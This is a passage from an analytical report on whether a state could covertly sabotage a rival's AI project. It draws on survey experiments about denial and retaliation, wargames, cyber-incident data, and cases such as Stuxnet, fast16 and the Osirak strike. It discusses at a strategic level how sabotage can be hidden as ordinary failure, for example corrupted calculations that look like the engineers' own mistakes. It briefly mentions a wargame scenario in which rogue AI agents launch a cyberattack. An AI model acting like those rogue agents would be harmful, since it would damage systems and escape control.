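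Even when the evidence against Iran was much stronger, a denial still made people less certain of Iran's guilt and less worried about their country's reputation, but it no longer affected how insulted they felt. Apart from its effect on certainty, the denial appeared to make people slightly more eager to escalate, though this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. People who are sure that a denial is a lie may resent being lied to. Bloch and McManus had considered this possibility but expected such people to see the denial as an attempt to avoid giving offense.

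The percentages are less certain than the overall effect of the denial, because the researchers randomly assigned the denial but not people's beliefs about it. Someone who opposed an airstrike might have expressed doubt about Iran's guilt to justify that position, especially since the survey asked about the airstrike first. We also can't add the percentages together, because the explanations overlap. A person who doubts that Iran was responsible also has less reason to feel insulted by Iran.

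Who might hold back depends partly on how much each explanation contributes. A president with good intelligence may have no doubt about the culprit, and then the part of the effect that depends on doubt would disappear. Bloch and McManus think reputation and insult matter at least as much to leaders as to the public. They matter less to foreign governments, but doubt can give those governments an excuse to stay out of the dispute.

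The researchers also expect doubt to become more useful to attackers. Laypeople find the evidence for a cyberattack hard to judge, and many no longer trust the experts who could explain it. Convincing AI fakes could also lead people to dismiss real evidence.

### An explosion in Poland

An earlier experiment found no such benefit. *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, by Pischedda and Cheon, describes a survey of 854 US residents in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Participants read about a major explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was sending weapons to Ukraine. Vladimir Putin had earlier warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the deliveries continued. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts considered Russia the likely culprit but could not rule out an accident.

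Russia claimed responsibility in one version of the survey and denied it in the other. Pischedda and Cheon found no statistically significant difference in support for an airstrike on a Russian base in Ukraine, or for war against Russian forces there. The survey could have missed a small effect, but it had nearly as many respondents as Bloch and McManus's first experiment, which found a substantial one.

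The results may differ because Iran is much weaker than the United States, while Russia has a large nuclear arsenal. Bloch and McManus expect a denial to matter less when the attacker is powerful, because many people will consider retaliation too dangerous whether or not the attacker denies responsibility. Americans had also been following the war in Ukraine for months, and many may have already made up their minds about Russia.

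Doubt explains the result less well. The Polish story left open the possibility of an accident, which a Russian claim of responsibility would have ruled out. If doubt restrains people, the denial should have had a good chance to restrain them here. Perhaps participants believed Russia was guilty whatever it said.

The Polish scenario is the closer comparison for a confrontation between the United States and China over AI because it also involves two nuclear powers. It suggests that a denial may add little to the restraint that fear of nuclear war already produces.

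Pischedda and Cheon also found that participants were less willing to give in to Russia's demand for an end to the weapons deliveries when Russia denied the attack. They suggest that an attacker who avoids responsibility may seem unwilling to take larger risks. It may also seem deceitful, so people doubt its implied promise to stop if they give in. This supports Poznansky and Perkoski's argument that an attacker seeking a concession has reason to identify itself. A state that only wants to delay a rival's AI project can ignore this drawback of denial, because it doesn't need the rival to agree to anything.

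### Certainty and anger

After most cyberattacks, the public depends on its government to say who was responsible and how sure it is. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) tested how much this matters by varying whether an attack was a cyberattack or a physical one, how much damage it did, how certain the attribution was and when it came.

Support for retaliation depended most on how certain the attribution was and when it came. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack. In a real case, the government would choose when to name a culprit and how confident to sound. It could emphasize its doubts if it wanted to avoid retaliating, or play them down if it wanted public support for a strike. According to Bloch and McManus, the accused government made no response in this experiment, so the results show the effect of an accusation rather than a denial.

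*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Jardine and Porter in which ambiguous attribution severely reduced support for retaliating against cyberattacks. It also cites Kreps and Das, who concluded that an assessment backed by both American parties can restore some of that support. Disagreement among politicians about who sabotaged an AI company could therefore reduce public support for retaliation, even if the attacker said nothing.

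People sometimes want revenge before the evidence is conclusive. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, asked 402 American adults about a terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties, probably carried out by a fictional group called the Sons of Freedom. Each participant read that the attack had hit either their own country or a foreign one, and that the group either had or had not claimed responsibility.

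When nobody claimed the attack, 51% of people who read about an attack on their own country blamed the group with at least some confidence, compared with 34% of those who read about an attack on a foreign country. When the group claimed the attack, the two shares did not differ significantly. Only about 100 people read each version, so the true gap in the unclaimed case could plausibly be from about 4 to 30 percentage points.

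The researchers think anger explains the difference in blame, because it makes people feel certain and want someone to blame. Across the claimed and unclaimed versions, 33% of participants whose own country was the target chose anger as the best description of their feelings, compared with 20% of the others. Mediation analysis supported anger as one reason for the difference. But the researchers did not ask whether participants wanted to retaliate, so the experiment can't show that anger would cancel the restraining effect of a denial.

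The study may help explain why allies disagree after seeing much the same evidence. In 2019, after attacks on tankers in the Gulf of Oman, the United States blamed Iran, while Japan and Germany said the evidence was insufficient. If a government's AI project were sabotaged, its public might likewise be convinced of who was responsible while its allies were not. Denial could then protect the attacker from joint sanctions, but the government it attacked might still retaliate.

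Shandler and colleagues found that deaths greatly increased the demand for retaliation. In their main experiment, 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched professionally made television reports about fictional terrorist attacks on railways. The attacks were either physical or cyber, and either lethal or nonlethal. Support for military retaliation was lower after a nonlethal cyberattack than after a physical attack, but a lethal cyberattack produced as much support as a physical one. Anger again explained part of the response, while fear did not.

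This fits poorly with Hedgecock and Sukin's finding that the scale of an attack made no difference. People may care more about whether anyone died than about how much damage was done. Differences in the scenarios and how they were presented could also explain the disagreement. Other experiments that Shandler and colleagues cite found the public reluctant to escalate after cyberattacks, even when the cyberattacks had the same effects as physical attacks.

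### West Point cadets

Sukin and Hedgecock tried to explain why some researchers find that deniable attacks provoke escalation and others find that they prevent it. They surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point about an attack on American forces training local troops in Somalia. The casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians.

The experiment varied the attacker (the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor) and the method (a cyberattack or an armed attack). Cadets could respond with an armed attack, a cyberattack or sanctions against either a state or the insurgents. They could also denounce the attack or do nothing.

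Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if cadets answered a cyberattack with armed force, or an attack by insurgents with an attack on a state. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed attack. They also escalated more often after attacks by insurgents (27.5%) than after attacks by the Iranian army (13.5%).

Part of this result comes from the list of responses the cadets could choose from. The harshest was an armed attack on Iran, which counted as proportional if the Iranian army had carried out an armed attack, so no cadet could escalate in that case. A real government could respond with a much larger attack than the one it had suffered, but the list did not distinguish between large and small uses of armed force.

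Sukin and Hedgecock recognized this problem and compared the cadets' answers with what random choice would produce. The table gives their figures for attacks by insurgents sponsored by Iran.

| Attack and choice of response | Milder than the attack | Proportional | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, if cadets chose at random | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Cyberattack, actual choices | 16% | 30% | 54% |
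| Armed attack, if cadets chose at random | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Armed attack, actual choices | 43% | 48% | 9% |

If respondents had chosen at random, escalation would have been 14 percentage points more common after the cyberattack than after the armed attack. The actual difference was 45 points, so the number of available options can't explain all of it.

But even if the cadets did not choose at random, the difference in escalation rates could still be misleading. Suppose that 60 out of 100 cadets always want to respond to insurgents with an armed attack, and the other 40 always want to respond with a cyberattack. After a cyberattack by the insurgents, 60% would count as escalating, and after an armed attack none would, even though no cadet's preferred response had changed.

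The cadets' preferences were less rigid. They were about 32 percentage points more likely to choose a cyber response after a cyberattack than after an armed attack, after controlling for differences in background and attitudes. But about a third wanted armed force after a cyberattack, and some of them may have favored it whatever happened.

Deniable attacks also drew milder responses. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27% of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. That fell to 7% when the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, even though 71% of the cadets who read that version thought Iran had strong ties to the group. Some said that striking the insurgents would discourage further attacks without starting a larger war with Iran.

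Cadets more often went beyond the original attack when it was a cyberattack, but the chance of any military response changed much less. It was about 6 percentage points higher after a cyberattack than after an armed attack, and the difference was not statistically significant. This experiment therefore gives little support to the earlier worked example, which raised the chance of retaliation after exposure from 0.5 to 0.8.

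It is also unclear how much of the result comes from deniability, since nobody in the story denied anything. Cadets may have answered cyberattacks with cyberattacks because they thought it fair, and may have preferred to strike insurgents because it was safer than striking Iran. A clearer test would have kept the attacker and method the same and changed only whether Iran admitted its role, as Bloch and McManus did.

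Research on proxies suggests that blame and retaliation don't always go together. Sukin and Hedgecock cite experiments by Williamson in which people blamed a state less when it acted through a proxy, but wanted forceful retaliation against proxies at least as much as against the states that sponsor them. They also cite a study by Leal and Musgrave, which found that Americans were more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack by a state or terrorist organization than for one by unaffiliated individuals. A government that hired criminals to sabotage an AI project might escape some of the blame without protecting the people it hired from retaliation.

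### Comparing the results

The experiments disagree partly because their authors used escalation to mean different things.

| What the researchers measured | Study | Result for denied or more deniable attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Support for possible responses | Bloch and McManus | Lower, but much less so when the evidence was strong |
| Support for airstrikes or war | Pischedda and Cheon | No significant difference |
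| Whether the response went beyond the attack | Sukin and Hedgecock | More often |
| Severity of the preferred response | Sukin and Hedgecock | Usually milder |

A response can go further than the original attack and still be fairly mild. If a government answers missiles with missiles, but answers a cyberattack by insurgents with an armed raid on their camp, only the raid counts as escalation, although the missile exchange is more dangerous. Both findings can therefore be true. Bloch and McManus found that denial reduced support for an airstrike, and Sukin and Hedgecock found that deniable attacks still drew responses that went beyond them.

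The milder responses in the cadet study are reassuring if an attacker fears a major war, but the frequent steps upward are worrying if it fears a series of increasingly serious exchanges. None of these experiments followed an exchange beyond the target's first response, so they can't show where such a series would end.

The results also do not give the probabilities that the worked example needs. A rating of 3 out of 5 for an airstrike does not mean there is a 60% chance of one. The president may reject an airstrike that most voters favor or order one that they oppose. The experiments are more useful for estimating how an admission might change public pressure than for estimating the chance of war.

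### Chinese citizens, leaders and AI projects

None of these surveys sampled the Chinese public, although China is the rival that American writers on AI sabotage usually have in mind. Bloch and McManus are fairly optimistic that their findings apply abroad, because a denial had similar effects on Americans with different levels of hawkishness, nationalism and trust. Only three of their 15 tests for differences in its effect on escalation preferences were statistically significant, and those three showed no clear pattern. But comparing Americans with one another is no substitute for comparing the two countries, because Chinese citizens would learn about an attack from state-controlled media, and their government might let them see only the evidence that suited it.

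The experiments provide little direct evidence about leaders. Cadets study cyber operations and escalation, but they don't decide whether their country goes to war. They also tend to be more hawkish than civilians. Pischedda and colleagues cite several studies in which foreign policy officials reacted to experiments and real events much as ordinary people did. Sukin and Hedgecock cite evidence from political elites in the United States, Singapore and India that more visible actions seem more severe to them. These findings give some reason to expect that hiding an attack would affect leaders, but officials also have intelligence, advisers and responsibility for the consequences, which a short survey can't reproduce.

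No survey experiment on sabotage of an AI project seems to have been published yet. Experiments about attacks on tankers, an arms depot, railways and soldiers in Somalia are poor substitutes. Shandler and colleagues' results suggest that the public might be less interested in revenge for a spoiled training run, because it would usually kill nobody. But people might react differently if they learned that their country had lost its lead in a technology they considered vital to its survival because of the sabotage.

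A useful experiment would therefore describe the same spoiled training run in several ways. Some participants could read that a company had lost money, and others that the country had lost its lead over a rival. The rival could claim the attack, deny it or say nothing. Researchers would need to give everyone the same choice of responses and report how many chose each one, not just how many chose to escalate. They would also need participants in both the United States and China, which may be difficult if Chinese authorities consider the subject too sensitive for a survey.

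## Wargames and incident datasets

The survey experiments recorded how individuals reacted to a single news story. In a wargame, a small team plays a government or military staff, argues over a fictional crisis and must agree on a plan, so researchers can hear why the players prefer one kind of attack to another. But the players' choices have no real consequences, so they may take risks they would avoid in office. Incident datasets list what governments actually did, but only in the cases researchers could find, and they rarely include the reasons.

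### Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a wargame to study how 580 players in 115 teams would use a cyberweapon in a nuclear crisis. They ran the game over two years at military colleges, universities and other institutions, mostly in the United States. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience.

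Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear power. In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces. Teams wrote a plan and chose from 16 possible actions.

The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyberweapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for a time. The instructions called it "relatively covert", though the rival might eventually trace it. Some teams learned that the rival had the same weapon.

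| Who had the cyberweapon | Teams using it, first scenario | Teams using it, second scenario | Teams using nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team only | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
| The rival only | – | – | None |
| Neither side | – | – | None |

More than 30% of the teams without the cyberweapon included one in their plans for the second scenario anyway. The nuclear percentages come from only about ten teams.

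Many players said they chose the cyberweapon because it was less escalatory than their other options, particularly since it was harder to see. But some also wanted the rival to notice it. One team wrote, "Try to keep undercover, but our goal is to show we can defend ourselves." The team didn't resolve this trade-off between staying hidden and being noticed, which also appears in the formal models.

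Players who had a hidden cyberweapon still planned large attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other means such as airstrikes, and only 4 planned to do so without it. Schneider and colleagues concluded that overconfidence in the cyberweapon encouraged more aggressive campaigns.

No opposing team responded to these plans, so the game shows only that players believed a hidden attack was safer. One team's plan suggests that they could be badly wrong, because that team knew its rival had the cyberweapon and authorized lower-ranking commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on its command system succeeded.

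Players had been more cautious in earlier games. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Schneider reported consistent restraint in the use of cyberattacks in Naval War College games from 2011 to 2016, which involved 150 to 200 American officials and experts. The later players may have been bolder because the researchers deliberately gave them a more powerful weapon than any state is likely to have.

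A target's reaction may also be hard to predict because its leaders have not worked out how to respond. Harding and Dickson's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* describes games in which American policymakers faced a deadly cyberattack and had "no coherent framework" for thinking about cyber conflict.

### Aircraft with and without crews

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the presence of a crew explains such differences in response.

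He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, which acted as American military planners. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was a drone, and for three it was a plane whose four crew members died. None of the drone teams recommended retaliatory military strikes, while all three of the others did. If losing a crew had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that recommended strikes were the three that had lost one.

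The players' discussions help explain the result. Those who had lost a Predator drone joked about it, and one team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". An officer whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But most of the discussion was practical. Teams wanted to prevent further attacks and protect America's reputation without starting a war, and those that had lost a crew accepted more risk to do so.

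Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average they wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers saved the pilot. So deaths were not the only reason they reacted more strongly to an attack on a crewed aircraft.

Lin-Greenberg argues that a government can disavow the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crewed aircraft, because it has no dead or captured pilot to explain. But he didn't vary how many people knew about the shootdown, so his results are better evidence about human losses than about secrecy. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot down drones when they expected no retaliation. This is similar to Carson's concern that restraint after covert attacks may encourage more of them.

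A spoiled training run, like a lost Predator drone, would kill nobody. But one player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and a government is unlikely to describe its most important AI project that way.

### Exercises on advanced AI

RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios.

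*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) contains the most relevant scenario. Players advised the US president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

Over six runs, players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who emphasized safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

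In these games, concern about safety led players toward a deal. This fits poorly with one of the motives that Hendrycks and colleagues give for sabotage, the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. The players may have thought that attacking China's project would make a safety agreement impossible, or they may have worried about AI in general rather than China's.

Predd and colleagues don't separate hidden from open action in their main findings. "Countering" China's progress could mean export controls, covert sabotage or something more forceful, so we can't tell which method players preferred.

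According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about an AI race, found that governments that saw themselves as falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers relied on facilitators' observations over 43 games rather than on a controlled comparison. No published exercise seems to have let some players attack an AI project covertly while limiting others to open attacks.

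Attribution was a central problem in another RAND scenario, in which rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report found that players needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A government whose AI project failed would have a similar problem, since the possible causes would include sabotage by human rivals and ordinary faults.

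### What states did after cyberattacks

Two political scientists, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, compiled the best-known dataset of cyber incidents between governments. In a 2014 article covering 2001 to 2011, they found 110 incidents, which they grouped into 45 disputes. Only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had any incidents. They counted an incident only if they could attribute it to a state with reasonable confidence.

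Valeriano and Maness found that cyber conflict was mostly limited, and later researchers have generally agreed that it rarely leads to war. In a 2016 study of week-by-week relations between rivals, they found that most types of cyber incident had no measurable effect on those relations. The exceptions were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, and attacks meant to change the target's behavior.

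A denial-of-service attack usually does little lasting damage, but the public notices it at once. Carson's theory could explain why it harms relations more than a quiet theft does. But such attacks often accompany a political dispute, as in Estonia in 2007, and the dispute alone may have harmed relations.

### Proxies and covert regime change

The evidence on proxies is less reassuring. Murauskaite (2024) classes a state's use of a militia or another group to attack a rival as a gray-zone act because it creates doubt about who was responsible. *Escalation Management in Gray Zone Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Murauskaite and colleagues, 2022) examines whether this doubt makes the attacked state less likely to respond with violence.

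Sukin and Hedgecock found that the attacked state was more likely to use violence when its opponent had used a proxy, whether or not the act that started the crisis was violent. If that act was violent, the attacked state was also more likely to respond in kind when a proxy had carried it out. They attribute this pattern to a wish to deter further use of proxies.

The team used data from the International Crisis Behavior project. *Regime, power, state capacity, and the use of violence in gray zone* (Murauskaite, Quinn and colleagues, 2023) uses these data for 1963 to 2015. A state is in crisis, by the project's definition, only if its leaders see a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and think that fighting has become more likely. Wilkenfeld, Murauskaite and colleagues (2021) said when presenting the proxy project that their data were limited and that they had not studied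 the attackers' intentions. A state might use proxies mainly in disputes that were already likely to turn violent, which would make proxies look more dangerous than they are.

Lindsey O'Rourke's data on American attempts at regime change cover a longer period after each operation. Her 2018 book lists 64 covert attempts during the Cold War and codes 25 as successful, meaning that they brought an American-backed government to power. In a 2016 study with Alexander Downes, she found that replacing a foreign government seldom improved relations with that country and sometimes made later military disputes more likely.

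A covert operation can therefore have harmful consequences that a record of immediate retaliation would not include. But the United States chose countries where it already saw a problem, and some might have become hostile or unstable anyway. The six overt attempts O'Rourke counted are too few to show whether acting openly would have led to more conflict. Overthrowing a government is also a much larger intrusion than spoiling a training run, so her figures can't be used to estimate the consequences of sabotaging an AI project.

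### Why the cyber and proxy results differ

States use both cyber operations and proxies partly to avoid blame, but Valeriano and Maness found that cyber incidents usually draw mild responses, while a study of proxy attacks found that they make violence more likely. Both findings can be true because the researchers selected events differently. Valeriano and Maness included cyber incidents whether or not the victim's leaders felt seriously threatened, while the proxy study included only crises in which leaders already thought fighting had become more likely. A proxy attack that leaders ignored would therefore be left out, but a comparable cyberattack could be included and recorded as drawing a mild response.

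Claims about proxies and cyberattacks also rest on different comparisons. Suppose the attacked state responded with violence in 30% of crises involving proxies and 20% of other crises. Proxies would then be associated with more violence, even though most crises involving them brought no violent response. The usual claim about cyberattacks is that violent responses are rare, which doesn't show whether they are rarer than after an equally damaging open attack.

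Proxies also kill people more often than hackers do, and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that this matters a great deal. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Wilkenfeld and colleagues found more violence even in crises that began without violence. The attacked state may also find it safer to strike a militia than its sponsor, as most of the West Point cadets did. Such a strike would count as violence even if it avoided a war between the two governments.

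The effects of an attack on an AI project may therefore shape the response more than the method does. Hired criminals who secretly altered some files might provoke a response closer to those in the cyber data, while a cyberattack that caused a fatal fire might provoke one closer to those in the proxy data.

### How the counts can mislead

Schneider and colleagues warn that large datasets on cyber and nuclear operations may be biased toward public events. Suppose governments carried out 200 covert attacks. The targets never noticed 120 of them, and discovered another 30 but kept quiet and did nothing. The other 50 became public, and 5 of those led to retaliation. A dataset of public attacks would show retaliation in 10% of cases, although the rate for all 200 was 2.5%.

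The public record could instead make covert attacks look safer than they were. If the targets had secretly retaliated for 20 of the 30 attacks they kept quiet about, the true rate would be 12.5%.

Including mild attacks can also make the average retaliation rate misleading. Of the 50 public attacks, 45 might be thefts of information that led to one act of retaliation, while the other 5 destroyed equipment and led to four. The average would still be 10%, but a government planning to destroy equipment would face an 80% chance of retaliation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that most publicly known cyber operations have served only tactical purposes, and he expects advances in AI to change some of the conditions that kept them limited. If he is right, past responses may be a poor guide to how states would respond even to future cyberattacks.

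Training an AI agent on past attacks doesn't remove these biases. In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise, members of Congress played the US government against an AI agent playing the Chinese government. The agent's developers trained it partly on more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, which exclude any that stayed hidden.

Attackers also choose when to attack. A government may strike when the chance of retaliation is 2% and hold back when it is 30%. On average, 50 attacks at the lower risk would lead to one act of retaliation, compared with 15 at the higher risk. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as military strength, but the attacker's private judgment of the risk seldom appears in the data.

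Lin-Greenberg considered a similar objection, that leaders might send drones only on missions where escalation is unlikely. He replied that China flies them over disputed seas, that the United States has sent them to the Baltic states, and that a rival's actions can make any mission dangerous. This shows that leaders don't reserve drones for safe missions, but they may still avoid the most dangerous ones. His wargames deal with the problem better because he, not the players, decided which teams lost a drone.

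A government that fears a rival's AI project has the most reason to attack when the project seems close to success, which is also when the rival has the most to lose. The government may therefore be unable to wait for a safe moment.

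## How much delay sabotage and destruction buy

An attacker that accepts the risk of retaliation still has to consider how much an attack would delay the target's program. Nuclear programs offer the best evidence, and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges, is the best-documented case of slow, hidden sabotage.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel and reports that a Dutch agent secretly installed it on machines in Iran in the fall of 2007. The early version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and a version introduced in 2009 changed their speed. Meanwhile, the operators saw readings that looked normal.

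The attackers seem to have limited the damage on purpose. *To kill a centrifuge*, by Langner, an expert on industrial control systems, argues that they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The early version of Stuxnet probably made the centrifuges wear out sooner. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that it interfered with only six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in a section of the plant. That could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious.

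Iran's centrifuges broke so often that sabotage could pass for ordinary failure. Officials close to the IAEA put the ordinary failure rate at up to 10% a year. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak in November 2009, so its staff could expect to lose up to about 870 a year, or 220 in three months. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges.

In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used the IAEA's quarterly reports to assess whether Stuxnet had damaged centrifuges at Natanz. In the worst-affected section, the number of cascades enriching uranium fell from 12 in June 2009 to six in November. By late January, Iran had disconnected at least 11 of its 18 cascades. Albright et al. considered bad parts or poor assembly as the cause, but neither would explain why the machines had run for so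 long before failing. Langner is more cautious, noting that nobody has published how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected, so the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

Stuxnet went undetected for about three years. Somebody submitted the early version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no security company understood what it was. The malware was discovered in 2010 only because it had spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers.

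Iran admitted the attack in stages. On November 23, 2010, the head of its atomic energy organization, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, but that Iranian vigilance had prevented any harm. The same day, the IAEA reported an unexplained halt to enrichment at Natanz. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was responsible. Six days after Salehi's statement, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded that the software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

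### Two years or nothing

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to years. In June 2012, David Sanger reported in The New York Times that the Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years. Barzashka found in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of any effect was circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought the attack might even have benefited Iran.

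The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright is president, took a position between these two. In February 2011 it called the attack's effect significant, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). But in a draft that Daily Alert quoted, it found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the buildup of low-enriched uranium. Iran could make its crude centrifuges faster than they broke, and hundreds of new ones had arrived as replacements, even though sanctions barred it from buying nuclear equipment abroad.

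Iran's uranium figures cast doubt on how much delay Stuxnet caused. Output rose significantly in the same quarter that many centrifuges failed. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily.

But Stuxnet could have delayed Iran even though the stockpile grew. Iran added an average of about 1,490 kilograms a year over those five years. If Stuxnet delayed production by six months, Iran would have had about 9,000 kilograms in 2013 without the attack, and the stockpile still grew almost tenfold with it. The figures rule out a long halt in production, but not a delay of some months. Albright and colleagues also note that the centrifuges were producing far less than their design allowed, so Iran may have missed its own targets even as output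 rose.

The disagreement is partly about what Stuxnet was supposed to delay. It could have delayed the plant's expansion by a year without delaying a bomb at all, because Iran was not making weapons-grade uranium at the time. In a passage that Firstpost quoted, Barzashka wrote that if Iran had been producing such material, a cyberattack could have given other countries valuable time to deal with the threat by other means.

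She bases her claim that Iran benefited on what the country learned from the attack. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports her view that the worm revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and may have led Iran to improve security. This is plausible, but the improvements may not have outweighed the damage.

### False results from fast16

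Another piece of malware from the same period, fast16, is a closer parallel to the sabotage of an AI project because it damaged no equipment. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne found it in 2019 but could not decipher it until he and a colleague used AI. SentinelOne's *fast16* (April 2026) dates the malware's core components to 2005 and says that it corrupted the results of high-precision calculations across an entire facility.

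Researchers at Symantec, another security company, confirmed the following month that fast16 interfered with software for simulating nuclear explosions. The engineers saw figures suggesting that their design had failed when it might have worked. Albright told Zero Day that a change of 1 to 5 percent would not have looked unusual to them but could have turned an apparent success into a failure. They would probably have revised their calculations, run the simulation again and got another bad result. Trying a different computer on the same network would not have helped. Thakur, one of the Symantec researchers, said that few people in 2005 would have suspected the computers.

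Zero Day considers fast16 and Stuxnet contemporaneous, because Stuxnet's developers were already preparing it in November 2005, three months after the date in the fast16 file. Headlines often describe fast16 as the older of the two. Albright is confident that the target was Iran, though he can't exclude North Korea or Syria. Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, which carries an analysis done with Symantec, calls Iran only a credible target and describes an operation sustained over several years.

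How much delay fast16 caused is unknown. Albright thinks it could have been very disruptive, wasting the engineers' time and lowering their morale, but he infers this from the code. It isn't clear whether any victim found fast16. If the target was Iran, there may also have been little weapons work left to delay. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped this work in 2003, while Albright believes it continued on a much smaller scale, mainly in computer simulations.

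SentinelOne calls fast16 a harbinger of sabotage against very expensive computing work of national importance. Training a leading AI model fits that description, and engineers disappointed by a model would also look first for mistakes in their own work. But fast16 was discovered 14 years after it was written, and only because stolen American hacking tools contained a reference to it. That secrecy is impressive, but it also means the attacker may never learn whether the operation achieved anything, unless it has a spy among the engineers.

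### Open attacks on reactors and enrichment plants

Bombing is not certain to cause more delay than false readings. The record of open attacks is mixed, beginning with Iraq's Osirak reactor. In April 1979, saboteurs blew up parts of the reactor at a factory in France. No government has admitted sending them. French engineers repaired the parts and the project continued. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly before it was due to start operating, and Israel announced the attack the next day.

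Iraq never rebuilt the Osirak reactor after Israel's 1981 airstrike. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a determined, secret weapons program. Dan Reiter wrote in 2005 that Iraq's nuclear staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Ten years after the airstrike, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

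Defenders of the airstrike can reply that Iraq had to switch to enriching uranium, which it found very difficult, and that it had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both accounts may be right. The attack removed one route to a weapon but made Iraq much more determined to find another, so how much it delayed an Iraqi bomb, if at all, depends on whether Saddam would have seriously pursued one without the attack.

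Syria, by contrast, is not known to have replaced the reactor at al-Kibar. It had depended on North Korean help, and civil war began four years after Israel destroyed the reactor. The attack therefore caused a permanent delay because Syria couldn't start again, but it is doubtful whether the same kind of attack delayed Iraq, which could. A leading AI company is more like Iraq, since its own staff know how to rebuild and its government would probably help pay.

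An attack can destroy equipment without stopping production. After the blackout at Natanz in April 2021, intelligence officials told The New York Times that Iran would need at least nine months to restore enrichment there. Yet within a week, Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60% with other centrifuges at the site. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* explains that although electricity is easy to restore, cutting it was so destructive because centrifuges have to slow down gradually and can shake apart if they stop suddenly. AI chips are less fragile, so a power cut at a data center would usually do little more than force an AI project to restart from its last checkpoint, unless it also damaged equipment.

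The open war of June 2025 produced estimates as far apart as those for Stuxnet.

| Who gave the estimate in 2025 | Estimated effect on Iran's nuclear program |
|---|---|
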